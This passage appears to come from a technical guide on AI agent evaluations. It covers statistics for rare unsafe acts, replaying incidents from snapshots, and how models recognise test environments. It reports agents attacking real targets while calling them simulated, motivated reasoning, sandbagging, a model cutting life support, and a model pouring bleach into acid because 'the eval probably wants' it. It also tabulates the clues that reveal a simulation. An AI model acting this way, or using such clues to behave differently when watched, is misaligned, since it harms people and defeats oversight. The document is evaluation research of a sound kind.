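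In the 25 runs with all 16 edits, the researchers also questioned Mythos 5 after every turn. As the attack went on, Mythos 5 stated more often that the maintainer was simulated. Opus 5 reviewed the new tool results and judged that they were evidence against this claim in 18 runs and for it in one. Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that Mythos 5 probably engaged in motivated reasoning, meaning that its wish to finish the task shaped its conclusion.

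### What could have distorted the comparison

The compaction process's original summary described real people as "personas" and parts of the real internet as simulated. The researchers replaced these words with neutral ones in every branch, including the one with no other edits. The results therefore show what happened when they added clarifications to an already corrected summary. Measuring how much the misleading words contributed to the attack would take another branch with the original wording.

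A summary also leaves out most of what the agent had seen. In September 2026, Anthropic published similar experiments on its own incidents, in which Claude models attacked real systems during misconfigured tests. In one of these incidents, Mythos 5 had almost stopped acknowledging, when asked, that its actions might affect the real world. Just after a compaction, which replaced its history with a summary, it acknowledged this in about 40% of answers. Compaction may therefore change a model's answers even if nobody edits the summary.

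Models may ignore edits that look out of place. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied this in a scenario where a model may blackmail someone to avoid a shutdown. They took reasoning from four open models and generated 100 continuations from each sentence. Inserting handwritten sentences that discouraged blackmail had little effect on average, as did inserting sentences from other models' reasoning. Sentences with the same meaning had much larger effects when the model itself had produced them at that point, and some eliminated the blackmail.

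By that logic, Mythos 5 may have kept attacking partly because it gave little weight to the 16 handwritten edits. In at least one run, it noticed contradictory statements in its summary. But it can't have ignored the edits altogether, since they changed its answers. The prohibition was also handwritten, and it stopped the attack in most runs.

Inserting a neutral statement into a model's reasoning can show how much of an effect comes from the act of editing. Anthropic did this for an internal research model that had attacked a real company and then stopped when it recognized the company's name. When Anthropic restarted the model from around that point, it stopped in only 5.5% of continuations, so the original outcome may have been lucky. It stopped every time when Anthropic added a statement to its reasoning that the situation was real, and never when the added statement was that the internet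 was simulated. With a neutral statement it stopped in 14%, so the effects of the other two statements should be measured against 14% rather than 5.5%.

The position of an edit can matter as much as its content. In Mythos 5's run from Anthropic's incidents, Anthropic inserted a message restricting the model to the systems named in its task. The model stopped at once in 90% of continuations when the message came last, in 55% when one turn of the model's work followed it, and in 40% when three turns did. Without the message, the model never stopped.

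The position of the text may help explain why the two investigations appear to conflict. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 always abandoned its original route when a tool result included one unambiguous line stating that a server was on the public internet, although in 22% of continuations it looked for a simulated alternative. Weaker signs of realism changed the model's statements but not its actions, much like the edits in UK AISI's experiment. Anthropic's line came just before the action, whereas UK AISI's edits were in a summary that could be dozens of turns old. The incidents also differed, so position may not be the reason. Testers could check by putting the same sentence in both places.

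Simulated tools can make an attack easier or harder than the original services would. In the new exercises, Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 gave practical obstacles as their main reason for not completing an attack. These models might have had higher attack rates if the simulator had let more attempts succeed. A model may also behave differently if it realizes the results are invented, though Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 9% of the runs based on the incident.

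The comparison between models is also limited because the summary described Mythos 5's work. For every other model, the experiment tests whether it will continue another model's attack, which it might never have begun itself. This is useful to know when several agents share a task, but it is weaker evidence of what the model would do alone. GPT-5.5 often continued Mythos 5's attack but never tried to deliver malicious code in the new exercises. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since preparing an attack counted in the first experiment but not in the second. Starting each model from a summary of its own earlier work would separate what it does alone from its willingness to continue another model's attack.

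### Rebuilding an incident without its saved state

Outside researchers usually have no snapshot or full transcript to start from. *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (Slocum, Palan and colleagues, 2026) used public information to rebuild the July incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, and ran each of its four steps 64 times. The rebuilt services were simpler than the originals, and the researchers tested one agent at a time, with a program imitating the others. They also had to guess what notes the other agents had left in shared storage, and those notes strongly affected how often an agent asked the others for help.

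## How many runs a safety result needs

Suppose a tester runs the mailbox test 200 times and sees one leak. The best estimate of the leak rate is 1 in 200, but the 95% confidence interval extends from about 1 in 8,000 to 1 in 36. More runs would narrow the interval, and how many the tester needs depends on the claim and on whether the runs all start from one mailbox or from many.

### Ten runs of the same benchmark

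*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* measures how much scores vary across repeated runs of the same agent. The researchers tested three open models, each with two scaffolds and two temperature settings. They ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, which produced 60,000 trajectories.

Most published scores come from one run per task, but the best and worst runs of each combination of model and scaffold differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Qwen3-32B with the R2E-Gym scaffold, for example, solved 21.4% of the tasks in its worst run and 26.4% in its best. A developer who tested it once before changing the scaffold and once after could report a 5-point gain even if the change had no effect.

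Setting the temperature to 0 didn't reduce the spread. The standard deviation of the ten scores stayed the same for two of the six pairings of model and scaffold and rose for the other four, though ten runs are too few to show that the rise was real. The setting also lowered the score of DeepSWE-preview, a model trained for programming, from 31.4% to 20.4% with the simpler scaffold.

Runs of the same task separated almost immediately. For DeepSWE-preview with that scaffold, the first difference came at a median of the fifth token at the usual temperature and the 56th at temperature 0. Two runs of Qwen3-32B on a Django task at temperature 0 began with the same 93 tokens, then one continued "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other "Let me check the Django source code". The first searched a single file and later put its new code in the wrong place, while the second searched a whole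 folder and solved the task.

The researchers also worked out how many runs a comparison between two agents needs:

n = 2 × ((1.96 + 0.84) × σ / Δ)²

Here σ is the standard deviation of an agent's score between runs, and Δ is the difference the tester wants to detect. The number 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. At the study's median σ of 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point difference takes nine runs of the whole benchmark for each agent, and detecting a 1-point difference takes 36.

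### At least one success, or success every time

An average doesn't show whether an agent solves the same tasks each time. Two other measures do. The first, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. If a task succeeded in c of m runs, the estimates are:

pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. A benchmark's score is the average over its tasks.

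If the office agent handles the mailbox safely in eight of ten runs, pass^5 is 56/252, or 22%. But pass@5 is 100%, because any five of the ten runs include at least three safe ones. A company that uses the agent every day needs it to be safe every day, so a claim of safe behavior should rest on pass^k rather than pass@k.

Tests of dangerous abilities are different because a success is the harmful result. An attacker using an agent to break into a server can keep trying and needs to succeed only once, so pass@k is the better measure. If the tester counts leaks from the mailbox as successes, the same arithmetic gives a 100% − 22% = 78% chance of at least one leak in five runs.

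DeepSWE-preview with R2E-Gym solved 34.4% of the SWE-bench tasks on a single try. Over five tries, it solved 52.9% of the tasks at least once (pass@5) and 15.5% every time (pass^5). If every task had the same 34.4% chance of success, these figures would be 88% and 0.5%. The measured figures are much closer together because the agent nearly always solves some tasks and nearly always fails others.

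Agents with the same average can differ widely in consistency. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* reports 20 runs per model on each of 507 office tasks, such as changing a hotel booking. Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi-K2.6 both succeeded in about 38% of runs, but Claude passed all 20 runs (pass^20) on 13.8% of tasks and Kimi on only 3.2%. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, found the same problem in newer models on this benchmark. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of runs but had a pass^20 of 47.5%, while Kimi-K3 succeeded in 57.4% of runs and had a pass^20 of 17.6%.

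The formulas work only when k is no larger than the number of runs, so 20 runs can't give an estimate of pass^1000. A company that expects to use the agent on a thousand mailboxes has to estimate the leak rate and calculate pass^1000 from it.

### Why 100 tasks run ten times are not 1,000 observations

Running 100 tasks ten times each gives a tester less information than 1,000 independent observations would. An agent that failed a task nine times will probably fail it the tenth time too, so the last run adds little.

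The variance of an average over N tasks with m runs each has two parts:

variance = σ_b² / N + σ_w² / (N × m)

The between-task variance, σ_b², measures how much the tasks' true success rates differ. The within-task variance, σ_w², measures how much results vary between runs of one task. Extra runs of each task reduce only the within-task contribution to the result's uncertainty, so the tester needs more tasks to reduce the between-task contribution.

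The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the between-task share of the total variance, σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_w²). If ρ is 1, each task either always succeeds or always fails, so repeating it adds no information. If ρ is 0, all tasks are equally hard, and a repeat is as informative as a new task.

*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) measured this correlation with 64 runs per question. It ranged from 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require reasoning and tools, and from 0.50 to 0.74 on FRAMES, which requires finding facts in several documents. The lowest value was for GPT-4o on the hardest GAIA questions, where it was right only 6.6% of the time and its rare successes were mostly luck. GPT-5 was right 44.2% of the time on the same questions, with a correlation of 0.63. Estimating the correlation also takes many runs. With only two runs per question,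 the estimate for GPT-4o on those questions would have been 0.43 instead of 0.30, because chance differences between questions would have looked like real ones.

The tester divides the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ to get the equivalent number of independent observations. The table assumes a correlation (ρ) of 0.7 and a success rate of 50%.

| How the tester spends 1,000 runs | Equivalent number of independent runs | 95% margin for other tasks of this kind | 95% margin for these tasks only |
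|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tasks, once each | 1,000 | ±3.1 points | ±1.7 points |
| 100 tasks, 10 times each | 137 | ±8.4 points | ±1.7 points |
| 10 tasks, 100 times each | 14 | ±26 points | ±1.7 points |

A developer checking whether an update changed an agent's score on a fixed benchmark can use the last column, but anyone who wants to know how the agent will do on other work needs the column before it.

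One formula that Mustahsan and colleagues recommend treats every run as independent, even repeated runs of the same question. For GPT-5 on 86 GAIA questions, it would give a margin of ±1.3 points, while their results table gives ±9.3.

In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 16 models five times on 99 programming problems. Treating all the runs as independent made the interval about half as wide as it should be for performance on new problems, and about twice as wide as it should be for performance on those 99. For the median model, unlimited repetition would have narrowed the interval for new problems by only 14%. Each run was a single answer at a low temperature, so repetition may help more with agents.

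On SWE-bench, DeepSWE-preview's score with R2E-Gym had a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, which implies a correlation of about 0.5 between runs' results on the same task. Averaging ten runs cuts the standard error from 1.5 points to 0.5 when estimating the score on those 500 tasks, but only from 2.1 to 1.6 when estimating it on similar tasks. The study's figure of nine runs for a 2-point difference therefore applies only to comparisons on the same tasks.

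A tester can also get a suitable interval without a formula, by resampling tasks instead of runs. *AgentS4D* (2026), a safety benchmark for office agents, derives many test cases from 76 source tasks. Its analysis draws 76 tasks at random with replacement, keeps all the runs for each, and recalculates the result. Repeating this 5,000 times shows how much the result depends on which tasks the benchmark includes.

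### When no run was unsafe

If the true leak rate is p, the chance of seeing no leak in n independent runs is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If an agent completes 100 independent runs without a leak, the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit on its leak rate is 2.95%. The rule of three approximates this limit as 3/n, where n is the number of clean runs. An agent that leaks in almost 3% of runs would therefore still have about a 5% chance of passing 100 tests in a row.

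Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that ruling out a rate of 1% takes 299 clean tests, ruling out 1 in 200 takes 598, and ruling out 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000. A higher confidence level requires more runs. *CORE-RL* (2026) requires about 45 clean runs to rule out a rate of 5% at 90% confidence, while 95% confidence would take 59.

Small tests can hardly distinguish a dangerous model from a somewhat safer one when harm is rare. Suppose one model produces harmful output for 0.1% of prompts and another for 0.05%. By Kaur's calculation, the safer model is only about 1.3 times as likely to get through 520 prompts without producing harmful output. Kaur concludes that for the rarest harms, developers should look for other kinds of evidence instead of building larger benchmarks.

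All these limits assume independent runs. Suppose 3% of mailboxes contain a combination of emails that always makes the agent leak, and the others never do. A tester who runs 100 different mailboxes once each has about a 5% chance of missing the problem, while one who runs ten mailboxes ten times each has about a 74% chance. If both miss it, both will report 100 clean runs and get the same limit from the rule of three. They also can't estimate the intraclass correlation from a clean result, so the only protection is to use many mailboxes from the start.

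### Estimating a rare rate by branching

Continuations from a snapshot can help find the cause of an unsafe act and can also measure its rate with less computation. Measuring the rate this way works if nearly every unsafe run first passes through some recognizable point.

Suppose the office agent sorts most messages by their subject lines and opens only a few. In 200 runs, it opens the planted email in 40. The tester saves a snapshot at that point in each of the 40 runs and starts five continuations from every snapshot, which makes 200. The agent forwards the salary file in 30 of them. The estimated leak rate is:

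40/200 × 30/200 = 0.20 × 0.15 = 3%

If the continuations are independent, the squared relative error of this estimate is about 0.80/40 + 0.85/30, or 0.048. The relative error is then 22%, and the standard error is 0.66 percentage points. With 400 complete runs from the start, the standard error would be 0.85 points, and matching the precision of the branching estimate would take about 670 runs. Continuations also use less compute than complete runs, because they skip everything before the snapshot.

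The gain is larger for rarer acts. Suppose a leak requires three steps in sequence, each with a 10% chance, so the overall rate is 0.1%. With 200 runs for each step, the tester can estimate that rate with a relative error of about 37%. With 600 complete runs, the tester would have a 55% chance of seeing no leak at all.

These calculations depend on spreading the continuations over many snapshots. Continuations from one snapshot share everything the agent read and did before it, so their results tend to be similar. If the correlation between them is 0.3, the standard error in the mailbox example rises from 0.66 to 0.86 points, and branching is no more precise than 400 complete runs. If all 200 continuations came from a single snapshot, the standard error would be about 4 points, which is more than the estimate. Adding continuations from that snapshot would barely reduce the error.

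The tester also has to use all 40 states or a random selection of them. Using only snapshots from runs that went on to leak would overstate the rate. To get a confidence interval, the tester can resample the original 200 runs, keeping each run's continuations with it.

The tester might also miss leaks in runs that never reach the chosen point. For example, the inbox listing might show enough of the planted email for the agent to follow its instruction without opening it. The tester can check for this by letting the other 160 runs finish and adding any leaks to the total.

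Statisticians call this general approach multilevel splitting, and physicists have used versions of it since the 1950s. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) adapts it to language models, but only to estimate how often a model's top choice is a particular token. Importance sampling is an alternative that needs no snapshots. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) makes a model more likely to misbehave, then gives each bad response a weight based on how likely the original model was to produce it. The estimate can be badly wrong if the altered model rarely misbehaves in the ways the original would.

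### Starting from states the tester prepared

Some evaluations start from intermediate states that people wrote, because the agent never gets that far on its own. Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind did this in 2024 with tasks related to self-proliferation, such as setting up infrastructure for a copy of the agent. They divided each task into milestones, wrote a starting state for every one, and gave the agent ten tries at each. On one task with four milestones, two Gemini models failed all 40 runs.

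In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) use such a record to ask how many attempts an agent can make while its chance of finishing the task stays at most 1%. Each try at one milestone counts as an attempt. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, the 40 failures support that 1% limit for at least 169 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, they support it for only ten. A real agent that saves its work is closer to the second case.

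Both figures assume that the agent does no better from states it reaches itself than from prepared ones, and the test doesn't check this assumption. An agent may understand its own notes better than someone else's, or find a route that skips a milestone. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by Højmark and colleagues that milestone estimates can understate how often an agent completes the whole task. Snapshots from the agent's own runs avoid unfamiliar states, but the tester needs some runs that reach the states to be saved.

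### One starting state or many

Li and colleagues restore the same records before every run of a task. *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) does the same with business software. This makes scores less variable and suits comparisons between agents, because they start from the same state. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark that measures how often agents cause damage, goes further and replays the same faults under each test condition. It can then compare conditions using the faults that caused damage under only one of them.

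Using a single starting state also limits how widely the result applies. Suppose the agent leaks in 1% of runs when the planted email comes from an obvious stranger and in 20% when it seems to come from the company's auditor. If the only saved mailbox has the stranger's email, 2,000 runs will give a precise estimate near 1% but won't reveal the 20% rate.

Testers can deliberately vary the starting state. In *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents*, Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026) rewrote software projects without changing what the programs did, for example by swapping the two branches of a condition. They tested two scaffolds and four models on 54 repair tasks from two benchmarks. Success rates fell by up to 6.7 points on the rewritten projects, and the fall was statistically significant in six of 16 combinations. When the changes affected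 too many files, agents often noticed and restored the original code, so Mahmud and colleagues limited some of the changes. Testers can also vary the simulated user. In *AgentLens*, Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues (2026) run each of 16 programming scenarios once with a relaxed user and once with a rude one.

For the mailbox test, the tester could write a program that chooses the sender, wording and position of the planted email, the other messages and the date. The tester saves each mailbox as a snapshot, so anyone can return to it later. The result then applies to the range of mailboxes the program can produce, and the tester should describe that range when reporting the rate.

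If new mailboxes cost nothing, the most precise plan is to run each one once. If they take work to build and check, some repetition is worthwhile. Zhou and colleagues give a formula for the best number of runs per task, which can be written as:

m = √((1 − ρ)/ρ × cost of a new task / cost of a run)

If the correlation is 0.5 and each mailbox costs as much as 25 runs, the tester should run each mailbox five times. Zhou and colleagues suggest estimating the correlation from a pilot with two or three runs per task. If leaks are too rare to appear in the pilot, the tester can estimate it from a more common step towards a leak, such as opening the planted email, though the two correlations may differ.

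## How models recognise a test environment

The office agent may notice something odd about its mailbox, such as an inbox with nothing older than a week or a company named Example Corp. If the agent concludes that it is in a test, it may treat the planted email differently than it would in a real office. Every run from the same snapshot contains the same clue, so averaging the results of repeated runs won't correct the problem.

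A model has evaluation awareness when it recognizes that it is being tested, and simulation awareness when it recognizes that the services or people it deals with are not real. Either can occur without the other. An agent might correctly decide that its mail server is a practice copy without suspecting that anyone is scoring its behavior. It might also know that it is being tested while it has access to real services. According to Slocum and colleagues, OpenAI's agents recognized a well-known public benchmark during the July 2026 incident involving Hugging Face.

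Järviniemi and colleagues expect these two kinds of awareness to bias results in opposite directions. A model that thinks its targets are simulated may attack them when it would leave real ones alone, so the test overestimates the danger. A model that recognises an alignment evaluation (a test of whether it acts as its developers intend) may behave better than usual, so the test underestimates the danger. But each kind of awareness can also have the opposite effect.

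| What the agent recognizes | How this could lower the leak rate | How this could raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Someone is testing it | It suspects a safety test and ignores the planted instruction | It suspects a test of skill and does whatever might count as success |
| The mailbox and its users aren't real | It takes the artificial setting as a sign of a trap | It decides that forwarding the file can't hurt anyone |

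There is evidence that recognising a test can make a model behave better or worse. *Value Leakage* (2026), a study of how models' values bias their answers, ran the same prompts with and without a sentence saying that they were part of an evaluation. For almost all the models tested, the sentence made them mention testing more often and reduced the measured bias. In Slocum and colleagues' reconstruction of the Hugging Face incident, however, the open model GLM 5.2 found that its network proxy was broken and concluded that it was in a constructed test of its capabilities. It then tried creative hacks outside the task's scope. What a model thinks a test is for can therefore matter as much as whether it recognises the test.

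### The clues that environments leave

Habdank (2026), in *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked*, put agents in charge of life support on a simulated moon base and sent them messages meant to persuade them to switch it off. In early runs the agents worked out that the base was a simulation, and their reports showed how. Readings were zero because the equipment had never run, and one agent reported that the simulation "has not ticked". Timestamps counted up from zero, and the crew had placeholder names. One agent identified the simulator from how the sensors were named.

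Habdank corrected each of these, but a correction can introduce a new clue. The clock had shown the same time at two readings within one shift, so Habdank made it advance slightly with each tool call. In *Trilemma* (2026), a study of how agents choose between honesty, confidentiality and finishing a task, a clock that advanced with each tool call was the main reason one group of agents treated their environment as simulated.

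Other documented clues come from simulated services. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) used a language model to simulate the results of an agent's commands. GPT-6 Astra found a genuine bug in a simulated CAPTCHA's code. It also sometimes recognised that the "user" was a program that answered every question with the same sentence.

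The table applies these clues to the mailbox test. "Inferred" means the clue follows from how snapshots and copied services work, but there is no documented case of a model using it.

| Clue | What the office agent might notice | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen clock, or one that starts from zero | Emails sent before and after a long task have the same time | Documented by Habdank |
| Clock tied to the agent's actions | Time passes only when it calls a tool | Documented in *Trilemma* |
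| Old clock | The machine says June, but an outside service says December | Inferred |
| Empty history | There is no old mail, and nobody has ever used the calendar | Documented by Habdank for unused equipment; inferred for mailboxes |
| Missing or broken network | Every outside address fails | Documented by Slocum and colleagues for a broken proxy |
| Generic names | The user is "Test User" at Example Corp | Documented by Habdank |
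| Recognizable software or benchmark | It knows the mail program from a published test | Documented by Habdank and by Slocum and colleagues |
| Implausible replies | A web page contains code that could never work | Documented by Souly and colleagues |
| Testers' files | A script on the disk labels the planted email as an attack | Documented by Habdank |
| No outside activity | No new mail arrives all day | Inferred |
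| Lost connections | Every program has to log in again at the same moment | Inferred |

Removing these clues doesn't guarantee that a model will believe the environment is real, because models also mistake features of real environments for signs of a test. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked Mythos 5 about the maintainer it had attacked in July, it sometimes argued that he must be simulated because the dates were in 2026, which was the correct year. It also cited his software's low download count, though many real projects have few users. It even took independent sources' agreement on the date as a sign of a well-made simulation.

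The task itself can also make a model suspect a test. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, separated this from the effect of the environment. They built a simulated version of the coding tool Claude Code and gave it tasks summarized from their own institute's real use of the tool. When shown a real and a simulated transcript, most models did worse than chance at identifying the simulated one, and the best was right 62% of the time. But in simulated scenarios where the model could sabotage safety research, every model judged the transcripts to be more like a test than the real ones.

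Making the test machine more realistic can't remove suspicion that comes from the task. This suspicion matters less if deployed agents get the same tasks, since they will be equally suspicious in deployment, but more if unusual events are more frequent in the test than in deployment. In the mailbox test, an agent that finds the planted instruction in its first email has more reason to suspect a trap than one that has already sorted 24 ordinary messages.

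### The comparison with malware

Computer security analysts have faced a similar problem for decades. They run suspicious programs in a sandbox to see how the programs behave, but some malware first checks for signs of a sandbox. If it finds any, it crashes, waits or imitates a harmless program. Analysts call such a check a red pill and an attempt to hide the sandbox a blue pill, after the film *The Matrix*.

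Aonzo, Francillon and colleagues (2026), in *Evasive Intelligence*, argue that the same thing could happen with AI agents, because their tools let them examine the test. An agent can search the disk for testing software, list the running programs to find monitors, measure how long things take, and check what it sees against the internet. It might also hide its abilities by failing on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. For example, it could do this in a test of hacking skill if it expected a high score to delay its release.

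The comparison with malware has limits. Someone wrote the malware to evade analysis, whereas an agent may behave differently in a test because of its training, instructions or scaffold, without any plan to deceive. Aonzo and colleagues also point out that an agent can find clues in what a situation means. It can consider whether its actions have real consequences, for example, where malware may look for a virtual machine. Disguising the virtual machine won't help if a planted email is implausible, and many agents run in virtual machines in ordinary use anyway.

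Recognising a test environment can bias the results in either direction. Malware that detects a sandbox usually hides its harmful behaviour, so analysts see less harm than a victim would. An AI agent that treats its targets as fake may instead do more harm in the test than it would outside it.

Aonzo and colleagues recommend treating attempts to probe the environment as a sign of risk. That makes sense for malware, but a careful agent also has good reason to check whether it could hurt someone, and penalizing all probing would discourage such checks. The research model that stopped its attack in one of Anthropic's incidents had earlier spent a long time testing whether the internet it had reached was real, though it first drew the wrong conclusion.

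### What models say about their surroundings

Järviniemi and colleagues read the full reasoning of eight models in UK AISI's 100 simulated hacking exercises. Each exercise began with a summary of failed attempts on a permitted target, and the model appeared to have internet access. Most models considered, in more than half of their runs, whether services such as GitHub were simulated, which is sensible because real hacking exercises often include simulated services. All the models except GPT-6 Astra stated more often that the services were real than that they were simulated, and many runs included both claims at different points.

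Models less often claimed that the tool results themselves were fabricated. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 24% of runs and six other models in less than 10%, compared with 89% for GPT-6 Astra.

Differences in how often models suspect an alignment evaluation make it hard to compare older and newer models. Mythos 5, which attacked most often, considered in only 2% of runs that the exercise might be an alignment evaluation. When the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified an alignment evaluation 45% of the time. Later Anthropic models suspected an alignment evaluation much more often, and they rarely or never tried to deliver malicious code. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether these models were better aligned or better at noticing the test.

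Simulation awareness and the attack rate both rose across OpenAI's models, from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra. The results could therefore make Anthropic's newer models look safer than they are and GPT-6 Astra look more dangerous than it is.

*SayDo* (Alt, 2026) measured whether models that control robots suspect they are being tested. Each task combines an ordinary instruction with a hidden hazard, such as pouring leftover bleach into a beaker of acid waste. In the single-turn versions, the model gives one answer or plan. In the closed-loop versions, it issues one command at a time and sees the result. Early versions of the benchmark presented the hazard immediately, and models often suspected a test, so Alt put one or two harmless jobs before the hazard.

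When their reasoning was visible, models suspected a test in 19% of hazardous single-turn episodes and 6% of hazardous closed-loop episodes. They rarely commented on the simulator's unrealistic images. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which accounted for most of the suspicion, acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where it suspected a test and 39% of those where it didn't.

Alt warns that simulations may underestimate how often robots act unsafely in real use, because DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely less often when it suspected a test. But the type of episode could partly explain this difference. The model acted unsafely in 2% of episodes in the simplest chat version and 80% in the robot simulator. If it suspected a test mostly in the single-turn versions, the episodes with suspicion would look safer even if suspicion had no effect. In one episode, the model reasoned that refusing might be the correct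 response in a test, then decided that "the eval probably wants the pour done" and poured bleach into hydrochloric acid.

Habdank's results also show that recognizing a simulation doesn't necessarily make an agent safer. Grok 4.7's reasoning used words such as "simulation" before the attack began in 75% of episodes. It did so in five of six episodes when the attacker's messages came through a channel the agent had been told to trust, and in five of six when the same messages came from a peer. The agent cut life support in all six trusted-channel episodes and in none of the peer episodes, so the difference came from the channel rather than from awareness of the simulation.

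### When a model says its targets are simulated

An agent that attacks someone and says the victim is simulated may sincerely believe that. If so, the attack is weaker evidence of what it would do to a real person. The agent may instead be using the claim to justify an attack it was going to make anyway, in which case it might make the same claim about a real victim.

In many tests, a model that says its environment is simulated plausibly believes it, because the claim is true. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 in a simulated version of one of its own incidents, and both took harmful actions in roughly 30% of runs, but only after stating that the environment was simulated. Because they were right, Anthropic is cautious about applying the result to the real world.

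Souly and colleagues found reasons to doubt this reading when they tested GPT-6 Astra. The model often called the same target real at one point and simulated at another, and it sometimes attacked targets that it had described as probably real. It also reported errors that didn't exist. In one run, it suspected that a file's hash was fake because it mistakenly thought the hash had 63 characters instead of 64. The model often said that it should treat the environment as real in any case, but then attacked.

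Souly and colleagues took the ten scenarios that had most often led GPT-6 Astra to attack and added a sentence saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. The model then completed the most severe stage of the attack in 4 of 49 runs, down from 26 of 50. The added sentence didn't include any information about whether the target was real, so a belief that it was simulated can't fully explain the earlier attacks.

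Anthropic looked for bias more directly by showing fresh copies of the model tool results from the Mythos 5 incident, one at a time. Without the task's history, the copies were much more likely to take the results as signs of a real system. Anthropic had said in July that its models appeared to attack real targets because they believed the targets were part of the exercise. In September it withdrew that explanation, saying it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said.

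UK AISI's researchers advise evaluators to treat harmful behavior as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model says it is in a simulation. They note that models called real victims simulated in both their own incident and Anthropic's. OpenAI has reported simulation awareness in 0.76% of its internal traffic, where the work was real. Attacking an out-of-scope target also breaks the rules of an exercise whether or not the target exists.

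The advice is a good rule for deciding whether a failure needs investigation, but the failure rate in simulation may still be a poor estimate of the real one. If the office agent leaks in 30 of 200 runs and calls the recipient fake in 25 of those 30, the tester should report both numbers.

### Awareness that doesn't appear in the transcript

Testers usually measure awareness by searching a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, for remarks about being tested. This misses anything the model doesn't write down, and the count depends on what the tester can see. In Habdank's evaluation, agents wrote a report for every shift, up to 24 per episode. After Habdank's corrections, the word "simulation" and its variants appeared in only three reports across 672 episodes, none of them written before the attack. Habdank found Grok 4.7's awareness in its reasoning, which was separate from the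 reports. GPT-5.6 returned no reasoning, so nobody can say how often it suspected a simulation.

Automatic searches can also miss what a model does write. Souly and colleagues found that their tools sometimes missed GPT-6 Astra's statements when run on whole transcripts, because the model's reasoning differed from that of earlier models. Checking each message separately worked better.

Rollback can also hide a model's awareness that it is being tested. Petri, a tool that uses one language model to test another, can return a conversation to an earlier point if the tested model says that it is in a test. Suppose the office agent says it suspects a test, the tool rolls back, and the agent doesn't mention it the second time. The suspicion would appear in a count of all branches but not in a count of final branches. In their case study, Souly, Kirk and colleagues therefore report awareness separately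 for the final branch, for any branch and as an average over branches. An agent that voices no suspicion may still suspect a test, so keeping only the branches where it says nothing may not make the test more realistic.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) looked for unspoken awareness of testing in six open models. It used linear probes, which find a direction in a model's internal numbers that separates test prompts from ordinary conversations. In each model, the best probe ranked a test prompt correctly against an ordinary one more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's responses to test prompts contained no sign of awareness. The probe's score for a prompt correlated only weakly (below 0.19) with whether the model mentioned testing in its response.

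Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a method that turns a model's internal state into text. One copy of the model describes the state, and a second copy tries to reconstruct it from the description. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, the descriptions showed signs of evaluation awareness 16% of the time, although Claude never mentioned it. On SWE-bench Verified the figure was 26%, compared with less than 1% in real conversations. The descriptions can be wrong and sometimes contain made-up details, so these figures are better evidence that unspoken awareness exists than of how common it is.

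### Testing one clue at a time

Testers can also measure a clue's effect without knowing the model's reasoning, by branching from a snapshot into two copies of the mailbox that differ only in that clue. *Value Leakage* used a simple version of this design in which the clue was a sentence announcing an evaluation, a much stronger signal than most clues.

Suppose one copy of the mailbox belongs to Example Corp and the other to a company with a realistic name. Each gets 200 runs:

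| Company name | Runs that mention a test | Runs that leak |
|---|---|---|
| Example Corp | 80 (40%) | 24 (12%) |
| Realistic name | 20 (10%) | 40 (20%) |

The realistic name raises the leak rate by 8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1 to 15. The comparison has to include all the runs in each copy. Comparing runs that mention a test with runs that don't, as in the figures from *SayDo*, could be misleading, because an agent that happens to reason more carefully may be more likely both to notice the test and to spot the attack. Comparing the two copies can also detect effects of unspoken awareness, because their leak rates could differ even if no run mentioned a test.

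The result still needs care because the name might affect the agent for another reason, such as making the attacker's message look less official. Both copies also share every other clue. If the mail server gives absurd replies, the agent may recognise the test in both copies, and changing the name would then make no difference. Aonzo and colleagues suggest running the same tasks in several versions of the environment and reporting the worst result.

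The tester also has to take the snapshot before the agent first sees the clue. In 52 of the 54 episodes in which Grok 4.7 referred to a simulation before Habdank's attack began, the first reference came during its first shift. Changing the company's name halfway through a run would be too late, and the old name would still be in the conversation.

### Keeping a fixed environment believable

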